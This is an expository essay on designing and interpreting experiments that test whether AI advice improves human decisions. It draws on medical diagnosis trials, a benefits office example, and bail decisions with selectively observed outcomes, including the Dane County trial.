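Most products show the advice from the start. In the two-step protocol, people record a decision before seeing the advice and may then revise it, so the evaluator can see what they decided without the model. This takes longer, and people may be reluctant to change a decision they have already made. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, review experiments in which asking for a decision first made people less likely to accept AI advice, whether right or wrong.

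Time pressure seems to strengthen the influence of whatever people see or decide first. In one experiment, people who first saw a wrong prediction moved further from it when they had more time. In another, people who first made their own decision were more willing to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared several arrangements across four medical tasks. They also tried one in which nobody sees the AI's advice. One person decides, and if the AI agrees, that decision stands. If it disagrees, a second person decides without knowing why the case has come to them. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses:

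| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Two-step protocol | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Second person if AI disagrees | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| People alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |

No order was best in all four tasks. The two-step protocol did worse than the AI alone in three tasks but much better in the X-ray task. Calling in a second person did best in three tasks, though its one-point lead on X-rays was not significant. On ECGs, it did much worse than giving advice from the start.

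In the ECG study, the researchers split 44 medical professionals into two groups, one for each order of advice, but measured unaided accuracy only in the two-step group. Part of the 16-point gap between the orders could therefore reflect a difference between the groups. The second-person results come from a simulation in which a computer drew pairs of people at random and combined answers they had already given. Real second readers might behave differently once they realised they saw only disputed cases.

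The second-person arrangement is a version of the merged arm, and Cabitza and colleagues give a formula for its accuracy. If *H* is the accuracy of people and *A* that of the AI, and their mistakes are independent, the final decision is right with probability

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it, and where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. For the benefits office's first trial, with caseworkers at 80% and the model at 86%, the terms add up to 91.5%, compared with the 84% reached by caseworkers who saw the advice. The second caseworker would have to read only the files on which the first caseworker and the model disagreed, about 284 of the 1,000.

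Independent errors are a strong assumption, because some claims are hard for everybody. If all caseworkers made the same mistakes, the second would always agree with the first, and accuracy would stay at 80%. Cabitza and colleagues' formula predicted 89% for endoscopy, but the simulation with real answers gave 85%. The office could repeat that simulation with its own records if several caseworkers decided the same files.

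It is unclear from other studies whether the AI should go first or second. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that chance could explain (interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence. An office should test the order it plans to use.

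Whichever order a study chooses, it shouldn't treat first answers in the two-step protocol as its human-only arm. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly specialists. Those without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those in the two-step arm did so in 25.4% of cases before they saw GPT-5's suggestions and 57.5% afterwards. The AI therefore appears to add 32 percentage points when measured within the two-step arm, but 20 when compared with the separate group. Perhaps people tried less hard when they knew help was coming. The trial did not test that explanation, and the AI group also had slightly more trainees, but a separate human-only arm guards against both problems.

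The order can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians in the AI-second arm pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Although the system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The office should generate the model's advice before the model receives anything the caseworker has written, because a second opinion that copies the first adds little.

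A screen can also organise the evidence without recommending anything. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 clinicians who made rapid decisions about 12 simulated trauma patients. Clinicians decided correctly more often when they saw organised information and then a recommendation than when they had no AI support. Organised information alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

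### What participants need to know

An experiment can show that AI advice improves decisions even if participants know almost nothing about the model. But Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if those people had enough information to work out the best decision, meaning the one with the highest expected score given what they could see. For example, taking an umbrella because rain is likely is a good decision even if it stays dry.

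A participant's best choice depends on how the researchers score decisions. In one example, a participant earns 50 cents for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is delayed. Declining a flight costs 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is delayed. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking has an expected value of −10 cents and declining has an expected value of +2 cents, so the participant should decline even though the flight will probably be on time. A researcher who scored the same decisions by accuracy alone would count most of these sensible refusals as mistakes.

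Participants also need to know how common each outcome is and how the advice relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which researchers tell participants that a model is 80% accurate and show them its confidence for each flight, but don't tell them how often flights are delayed. Participants can't tell whether the confidence figure takes the model's prediction into account. If explanations then lead them to follow more wrong advice, the researchers may conclude that they overrelied on the model, although even a perfectly rational person could not have known what to do.

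Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Twenty-five judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one used to reward them.

One objection is that real caseworkers get no such briefing and rely on experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that, without the briefing, the experiment also tests whether that experience matches the cases the researchers chose. They suggest recording people's own judgement first, then measuring how well they choose between it and the AI's. Their standard would be too strict for an office that only wants to know which workflow makes fewer errors, and they accept that a randomised experiment can answer that question without it. The standard is appropriate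 when the results will be used to tell caseworkers that they rely on the model too much.

The benefits office can meet this requirement fairly easily. Before the test, it tells caseworkers what share of the claims are eligible, how often the model is right on claims like these, and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. It then scores their decisions using the same weights for the two errors. The briefing has to describe the test itself. If the model is 86% accurate in general but the office has added wrong advice to the test, as a later section explains, quoting 86% would mislead caseworkers. If caseworkers learn the right answer after each claim, they will also learn about the model, so their early and late decisions won't be comparable.

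Once people have this information, researchers can study why they decide badly, which matters because different causes need different remedies. People may start with a wrong idea of how common ineligible claims are, misread the screen, give the advice the wrong weight, or reach a sensible belief and then make a choice that doesn't fit it.

### How many claims

The office's apparent gain is 1 point, from 88% to 89%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. These choices supply the 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases in each arm:

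*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.89 × 0.11 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 16,000

The last term makes small differences expensive, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of claims:

| Accuracy with AI, against 88% without | Claims needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 89% | 16,000 |
| 90% | 3,800 |
| 91% | 1,600 |
| 93% | 540 |

By contrast, showing that 89% beats the 82% of a lone caseworker takes only about 390 claims per arm.

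With 1,000 claims per arm, the 95% interval around the difference is

± 1.96 × √(0.2035 ÷ 1,000) ≈ ± 2.8 points

where 0.2035 is the sum in the brackets above. An observed gain of 1 point would be compatible with anything from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 3.8.

These calculations assume that claims are independent. If the office randomises caseworkers, it needs more claims, because decisions by the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. The number of claims must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of claims per person. With 20 caseworkers per arm, 50 claims each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 1,000 claims in each arm then give about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the interval widens to ± 5.2 points.

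Few offices can run a trial with 32,000 claims. A trial can be smaller if different staff decide the same claims under each workflow, because only claims that exactly one workflow gets right then affect the comparison. If those make up 9% of claims, about 7,000 claims in total are enough. The panel of senior adjudicators needs to review only the roughly 630 on which the workflows disagree, without knowing which workflow produced each decision. This review won't show the overall accuracy of either workflow, and the office must process every claim twice.

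The office could also ask the easier question of whether the AI lowers accuracy by more than a set limit. Managers may accept a small loss if the AI saves a lot of staff time, just as the MASAI breast screening trial allowed for a limited increase in missed cancers. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points takes about 1,800 claims per arm if the AI actually raises accuracy by 1 point, and about 4,100 if it has no effect. The office has to set the 2-point limit before it sees any results.

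Using harder claims can make a difference between workflows easier to detect, but the office must then weight the results back to its normal mix of claims. A graded score, which gives partial credit for good reasoning, also provides more information per case than marking each decision right or wrong. If the study would still need more cases than the office can get, the office should publish the interval, acknowledge that it can't choose between the workflows on accuracy, and choose on cost, delay and the kinds of error each one makes.

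### What the physician trials did

The best-known trial of this kind tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 American physicians in late 2023 to work with or without the model. Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they were not in the model's training data. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all parts of the answers without knowing which group they came from.

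The researchers had planned for about 225 cases, enough to detect a difference of 8 points after allowing for several cases per physician. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two physician groups was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which makes a large benefit unlikely but a modest one possible.

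A hospital could not run the workflow that scored 92%. Clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, ordered tests and summarised the results. The researchers refined a prompt over several attempts and entered it themselves, three times for each of the six cases. Physicians in the trial got an ordinary chatbot and no training. The gap between 92% and 76% therefore combines the effect of physicians rejecting good advice with the effect of their getting worse advice because they prompted less skilfully. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial did not test any explanation for the gap.

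Everett and colleagues reused the same cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the physician's. For their model-only arm, they scored the answers the system gave when physicians themselves pasted in the cases, which is closer to the advice people really saw. The main results of the trials with a model-only comparison are:

| | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
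|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, average score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, right diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | no significant difference from physicians |

The rows use different cases and measures, so comparisons across rows mean little. Everett and colleagues took their no-AI figure from first answers in the two-step arm. The kidney trial gives reason to distrust figures taken this way, but this one is probably sound because it is close to the 74% that Goh and colleagues measured in a separate group on the same cases.

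In the kidney trial, physicians corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 had offered the right one. The 93 they did not correct account for much of the gap between 57.5% and 77.1%.

Cusacovich and colleagues tested a setting closer to a real consultation. Physicians spoke aloud with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o, while an AI copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The gain was 12.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6, and consultations took about 11% longer. The physician's first-choice diagnosis improved by 9.2 points, but this was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

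Two features of the design limit how far that gain applies to a clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases, and an exploratory analysis found that the copilot helped most on the hardest ones, while physicians did better without it on the easiest quarter. The researchers also barred physicians from using any references, and the kidney trial likewise gave its no-AI group no alternative to GPT-5. Doctors can normally look things up, so both trials probably overstate the benefit over normal practice. The lack of references can't explain every gain, since Everett and colleagues' physicians did have them.

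The copilot's standalone results don't describe a model-only workflow either. It had only the information that the physician's questions drew out of the patient, so its performance depended on the physician's interviewing. But running it silently in the no-AI arm was a good idea. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. Without the silent run, readers might have attributed all 55.8% to deference to the copilot. The difference of 17 percentage points was uncertain, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

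Other trials also report gains on written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about treatment and care in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which had 92 participants. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found an improvement with GPT-4o among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. The largest gain was in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, where physicians scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. All 60 physicians in that trial had training in AI, so without an untrained group we can't tell how much the training contributed.

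Results from real patients are less consistent. Specialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE preferred the AI-assisted assessment for 46.7% of the 107 patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. These results are experts' opinions of written assessments, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

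*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used stricter measures at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, the revised plans were not significantly closer to the physicians' decisions, and health workers did not detect significantly more of the conditions that the laboratory tests found. If health workers had put less effort into their drafts because they expected help, the design would have exaggerated the benefit, which strengthens the finding of no significant benefit.

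## Scoring decisions when some outcomes are never observed

In the trials described so far, researchers could score every decision because graders, an expert panel or a laboratory test supplied an answer whatever the participants decided. In many institutions, some decisions prevent anyone from learning the answer. In the United States, for example, a judge may release an arrested person on a promise to return to court, or may demand a cash deposit first. The judge tries to predict whether the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without bail. The court finds out if the judge releases the person on a promise, but if the judge demands cash, nobody learns what the person would have done without that demand.

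Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from credit, hiring, child welfare, medical testing and financial auditing. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. The benefits office has the same problem whenever eligibility depends on facts outside the file. If it checks declared earnings against tax records a year later, but only for the people it pays, it will find many of the ineligible claimants it paid but none of the eligible ones it refused, unless they appeal.

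### Why scoring the observed cases misleads

If judges are scored only on the people they release, a judge could get a nearly perfect record by releasing a handful of the safest people each month and demanding cash bail from everyone else.

The shortcut fails for models too, because a human chose which people the model is tested on. Imagine a judge who releases defendants with long criminal records only if their families come to court to vouch for them. The model has the records but no information about the families. The released defendants with long records do fairly well, so the model's lenient predictions for them look accurate. If the model decided alone, it would also release people with long records and no family support, and the data don't show how those people would behave.

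*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on people a human has already selected estimates how likely an outcome is in that group, not in the whole population. Standard corrections for a skewed sample assume that every kind of case has some chance of ending up in the data. That is hard to believe when the people doing the selecting are trying to predict the same outcome, since there are some defendants no judge would release.

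### Finding the difference between two unknown error rates

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids guessing the missing outcomes. The court randomly chooses the cases in which the judge sees the model's recommendation. The method assumes that the recommendation affects what defendants do only by changing the judge's decision. The researchers define errors by what a defendant would do if released without cash bail. One error is releasing someone who then causes trouble, and the other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused none.

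Here are the results from an invented court:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then failed | 150 | 130 |
| Released without incident | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |

The court can count the failed releases, which fell by 20. It can't count the unnecessary bail cases, because the bottom row also includes people who would have failed if released. But everyone who would cause no trouble if released is either in the middle row or among the unnecessary bail cases. Random assignment makes the number of these people the same in both columns, on average. If 10 fewer of them were released, 10 more must have faced bail.

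In symbols, let *F* be the share of cases released that failed, *S* the share released without incident and *B* the share with unnecessary bail, with 0 for the judge alone and 1 for the judge with advice. Then

*S*₀ + *B*₀ = *S*₁ + *B*₁, so *B*₁ − *B*₀ = *S*₀ − *S*₁

and the change in the error rate is

(*F*₁ − *F*₀) + (*S*₀ − *S*₁) = (0.13 − 0.15) + (0.60 − 0.59) = −0.01

The advice reduces the error rate by 1 point. (One line of the journal article reverses the sign of the second equation, but the theorem that follows it is correct.) The error rates themselves remain unknown. If none of the 250 people who faced bail without advice would have caused trouble, the judge was wrong in 40% of cases alone and 39% with advice. If all of them would have, the figures are 15% and 14%. The difference is also 1 point for any number in between.

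The benefits office can check this arithmetic on its 1,000 closed claims, because its panel established the right answers for them. Under the existing process, the office granted 80 ineligible claims and 610 eligible ones. With AI advice, it granted 55 ineligible claims and 595 eligible ones. From the grants alone, the office can calculate that AI advice resulted in 25 fewer wrongful grants and 15 more wrongful refusals, or 10 fewer errors overall. This matches the panel's result without requiring anyone to review a refusal.

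A small change to the court's figures shows how the shortcut can mislead. Suppose that with advice the judge had released only 570 people without incident, and 130 had failed, as in the court's figures. The failure rate among released people would still fall from 20% to 18.6%, but the error rate would rise by 1 point, because the judge would have prevented 20 failed releases while setting bail unnecessarily in 30 more cases.

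Whether the advice helps also depends on how bad each error is. If unnecessary bail counts twice as much as a failed release, the original figures give −20 + 2 × 10 = 0, and the advice makes no difference. At any higher weight, the advice does harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of weights over which each workflow is preferable, so that readers can apply their own weights.

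### What the method requires

An evaluator scores each case +1 if the person was released and failed, −1 if the person was released without incident, and 0 if the judge set cash bail. The difference between the two averages is the change in the error rate. In the invented court, the averages are −0.45 and −0.46.

Missing outcomes make this estimate much noisier than one based on complete answers, because it depends on the difference between two large shares. To detect a 1-point gain, the sample-size formula in the previous section gave 16,000 cases per arm, but with the invented court's figures it gives about 83,000. According to a table in Ben-Michael and colleagues' *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a trial like theirs would have only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point difference with 2,000 cases, and a 62% chance with 5,000.

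The calculation also requires that advice affect outcomes only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant that a computer has rated them high risk, the defendant may behave differently after release. The advice may also lead the judge to add conditions that the researchers don't count as part of the decision, such as weekly reporting to an officer, which may make a released person less likely to fail. In either case, the two arms would no longer contain equal numbers of people who would cause no trouble if released, and the calculation would be wrong.

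### Bounding a model that never made a decision

Many courts can't let a model decide alone, so the experiment has no model-only arm. The model can still produce a recommendation for every case, and the evaluator can work out part of what would have happened if the court had followed it. These are the invented court's cases again, divided by what the model recommended:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
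|---|---|---|
| Model recommends release, judge releases | 550 (90 fail, 460 don't) | 570 (95 fail, 475 don't) |
| Model recommends release, judge sets bail | 90 | 70 |
| Model recommends bail, judge releases | 200 (60 fail, 140 don't) | 150 (35 fail, 115 don't) |
| Model recommends bail, judge sets bail | 160 | 210 |

When the model is compared with the judge deciding without advice, the cases where they agree don't affect the difference in errors, because both are right or both are wrong. In the 200 cases where the model would have set bail and the judge released the person, the outcomes are known. The judge was right in 140 of these cases and the model would have been right in the other 60, so the model would have made 80 more errors in this group.

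The comparison is difficult because we never observe outcomes for the 90 people whom the model would have released but the judge did not. If all of them would have failed, the model would be wrong about all 90 and make 170 more errors than the judge overall. If none would have failed, the judge was wrong about all 90, and the model would make 10 fewer errors overall. Without further information, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 17 percentage points higher than the judge's to 1 point lower.

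The other arm narrows that range. With advice, the judge released 20 more of the people whom the model would release, which revealed more outcomes. Among all the people the model would release, at least 95 would fail and at least 475 would not. In the first arm, the judge released only 90 of those who would fail and 460 of those who would not, so at least 5 of the 90 people who faced bail would have failed and at least 15 would not have. Only 70 cases remain uncertain, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 14 points worse than the judge, though sampling error would widen it.

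The width of the range is twice the share of uncertain cases, because each one is an error by either the judge or the model. If unnecessary bail has a weight other than 1, the multiplier is 1 plus the weight. The range is therefore narrow when the judge releases most of the people the model would release. Cases where the judge releases someone the model would not release don't widen the range, because releasing someone reveals the outcome. A model that is harsher than the judge is therefore easier to evaluate than one that is more lenient. Grouping cases by characteristics such as age or prior convictions can narrow the range further.

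Sometimes the bounds are too wide to be useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied the method to data on 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania, where judges had sentenced everyone without an algorithm's advice. In 27% of cases, a judge had imprisoned someone the algorithm predicted would not be rearrested. Without a second arm, the formula gave a range more than 50 points wide that included zero, so the data could not show whether the algorithm or the judges made fewer errors.

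### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues' main application is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. Imai's (2024) slides about the trial describe a simple scoring method in which, for example, a pending charge at the time of arrest adds three points to the total for new crime. The assessment rates the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6 and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed table then turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, Wisconsin's term for release on a signed promise to return.

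In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks gave the judge a printout of the score when a case number ended in an even digit. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the defence lawyer, none of which the score used.

The published analysis covers 943 first arrests in which the judge did not see the score and 948 in which the judge did. The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in 69.9% of the first group and 75.5% of the second. In most disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. Without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom it would have recommended bail and set bail for 89 for whom it would have recommended release.

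Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, taken from a slightly earlier version of the data, make it possible to repeat the calculation:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Failed releases fell by 1.07 points. Releases without a new crime rose by 0.67 points, so unnecessary bail fell by the same amount. The error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for the details of each case and found no significant change. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a change of several points in either direction.

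Following the score automatically would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The article's abstract makes the broader claim that replacing the judge with the score worsens overall performance. For new crime, the evidence supports this only if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a failed release. At lower weights, including equal ones, the bounds don't show which performs better. For violent crime, the judge performs better at any weight of 0.35 or more, according to an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). The score was not shown to perform better at any weight the researchers tried.

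The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model now far behind newer ones, the facts used to calculate the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge, and it made more errors overall even with equal weights. But it had neither the police account nor the lawyers' arguments, and the researchers used only one prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

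In these data, releasing everyone without cash bail, a rule that needs no model, would beat the judge's decisions if unnecessary bail is considered more than about twice as bad as a failed release. A court that weighs the two errors this way could improve its decisions more cheaply by setting bail less often than by buying a better score.

Greiner, one of the researchers, suggested in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the score had been set too harshly and that recalibration could fix this. A county could use the bounds to check a more lenient cut-off on existing data before trying it in court, although the bounds would be wider for the reason given above.

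### How far the Dane County result goes

According to the Harvard Gazette, all the decisions came from a single judge. Another judge might follow the score more closely, or make more errors that the score could help correct. The accuracy analysis also uses interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method. The interim data cover 12 of the trial's 30 months, with one year of follow-up instead of two (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

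The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), used the full data and found that the score changed some decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But across all defendants, the groups did not differ significantly in new crime (28% with the score, 27% without), time in jail or missed court dates.

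Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, which came with a recommended level of supervision. If the score led to closer supervision of people on signature bonds, it could have changed their behaviour without changing the bail decision, which would violate the method's main assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues left supervision and other conditions of release out of their analysis.

A deeper objection is that the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would fail if released without it, even if bail does nothing to prevent the failure. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 110 of the 481 people who faced cash bail later committed a new crime. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. A judge could therefore make more accurate predictions without preventing more crime. Imai and colleagues tried to separate people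 whom bail would deter from those who would offend either way and those who would not offend at all. This distinction is closer to what a court wants to know, but drawing it requires stronger assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

Dane County can no longer easily repeat the comparison because it ended the group without the score. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

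### Deciding when to show the advice

Advice that makes no difference on average might still help with some cases and hurt with others. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their calculation to cases with different combinations of risk scores and looked for the rule that would produce the fewest errors. They required the rule to be consistent, so that if it showed the advice for one set of scores, it would also show it for any higher set. (They tried the reverse pattern too, which did slightly worse.)

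Under the best rule, the judge would see the recommendation only when the ratings for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. The estimated gain over never showing the recommendation was 1 point, well within the trial's margin of error. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same cases they used to estimate its gain.

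They also asked when the judge should follow the recommendation. Because the model's error rate can only be bounded, they let the model override the judge only where it would do better even if it were wrong in every uncertain case. Only the same extreme cases qualified, and the gain was 0.4 points. This rule suits a court that trusts its judge more than the model. A court with weak judges might find it too cautious, since it leaves the decision to the judge whenever the evidence is unclear.

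### Other ways to establish the right answer

An institution that can't run such an experiment can instead use differences between decision-makers to learn about the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, the lenient judges will release some people whom stricter judges would hold, and the court can observe how those people behave. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes uses of this idea in bail and immigration enforcement. The method fails if the lenient judges get easier cases, and it provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge would hold.

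Agreement between experts can substitute for some of the missing outcomes. If several experienced officials would all refuse a case, an evaluator can assume that refusal is right. That assumption may be wrong if the officials share a bias, which is also the risk with auditors who share the office's habits. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that using expert agreement improved models except when the experts shared a bias.

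Evaluators can also estimate missing outcomes statistically. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tried five ways of estimating whether people would have missed court and assessed the resulting models from a legal perspective. These estimates are guesses, so evaluators should repeat the comparison between workflows using several methods. If different methods favor different workflows, evaluators can't tell from the data which workflow is better.

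Expert panels, like the one at the benefits office, can review refusals as well as grants, so they avoid the gaps. But they judge the file, which may be wrong. If a claimant hid a second job, the panel will mark a grant as correct, and a model that detected the deception will be marked wrong. Panels also can't know what someone would have done under a different decision, so a panel reviewing bail cases would only add its own predictions to the judge's. In some cases several answers are defensible, and a later section covers methods for these.

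Later audits can uncover facts that were missing from the file. But they are expensive, and offices tend to audit the claims that look suspicious, which creates another selective sample. If the office uses the model's flags to choose which claims to investigate, it will find more of the fraud the model flags and less of the fraud the model misses, so the model will look better than it is. Random audits of both grants and refusals avoid this bias.

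Waiting for real outcomes is less objective than it seems, because institutions often record a substitute for what they want to know. Courts record arrests, so someone who commits a crime without being caught counts as a successful release, and someone in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to count as a failure. Circumstances can also change between the decision and the check. A claimant who was eligible in March may have a well-paid job by the time the office checks the tax records, so the check should use the earnings from March.

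Some institutions can obtain the missing outcomes by making a few random exceptions. A bank could lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants it would narrowly have refused, and the benefits office could pay some borderline claims while it investigates them. The cost is a few bad loans or overpayments. A court would find this harder to justify, because it would be knowingly releasing some people it considered dangerous, and a mistake could harm someone who never agreed to the experiment.

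## Comparing the three results and choosing a workflow

An evaluator who has scored all three workflows can compare them with two subtractions. Let *H* be the accuracy of people working without AI, *M* that of the model alone and *C* that of the combined workflow. Then

augmentation = *C* − *H*

synergy = *C* − the larger of *H* and *M*

In the benefits office's first trial, augmentation was 84 − 80 = 4 points and synergy was 84 − 86 = −2 points. For the later test on closed claims, *H* is the accuracy of the full existing process. This was slightly higher than the model's accuracy, so augmentation and synergy were both 89 − 88 = 1 point.

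Augmentation is an easy standard to meet when the model outperforms the staff. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can then improve just by accepting every recommendation, so it is unclear why the process needs them unless law or ethics requires human involvement.

Synergy is a harder test, and random error makes it slightly harder than it should be. If people and the model are equally good, whichever scores higher by chance becomes the benchmark the combined workflow must beat. The office should therefore report *C* − *H* and *C* − *M* separately, each with its interval.

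### The joint table

The three totals don't show whether the existing process and the model fail on the same claims. For that the office needs to cross-tabulate them:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process right | 790 | 90 | 880 |
| Existing process wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 790 + 90 + 80 = 960 claims right, 80 more than the existing process. The combined workflow gets 890 right, a gain of 10 out of a possible 80.

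If the human and the model made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 16 of the 1,000 claims (0.12 × 0.13 × 1,000). Here both are wrong on 40, perhaps because some claims include illegible payslips. The more their mistakes overlap, the less combining their decisions can help.

The comparison between the existing process and the model depends only on the 170 claims where exactly one is right. The existing process is right on 90 of them and the model on 80. The 95% interval for that difference of 10 is about ± 1.96 × √170 ≈ ± 26 claims, so the office can't tell which is more accurate. If the office knows only that the two disagree, its best policy is to side with the existing process every time, which again gets 880 claims right. To also get any of the other 80 right, it needs some indication of which is right on a given claim.

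*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts needed to build such tables for seven medical studies that used the two-step protocol. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from video clips. They were right 77% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 80% afterwards, while the AI was right 73% of the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the AI's, they would have scored 87%, so they achieved about a third of the possible gain. In the knee MRI task that Cabitza and colleagues also reported, choosing perfectly would have given a score of 95%, but the radiologists' final answers were right 77% of the time, below the AI's 80%.

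Three of the seven studies showed synergy. In all three, the doctors' first answers were more accurate than the AI's, and in the other four the AI was ahead. (In one of the three, on spine X-rays, doctors also beat the limits of mere choosing: they reached the right answer in 10 of the 14 cases where both their first answer and the AI's were wrong.)

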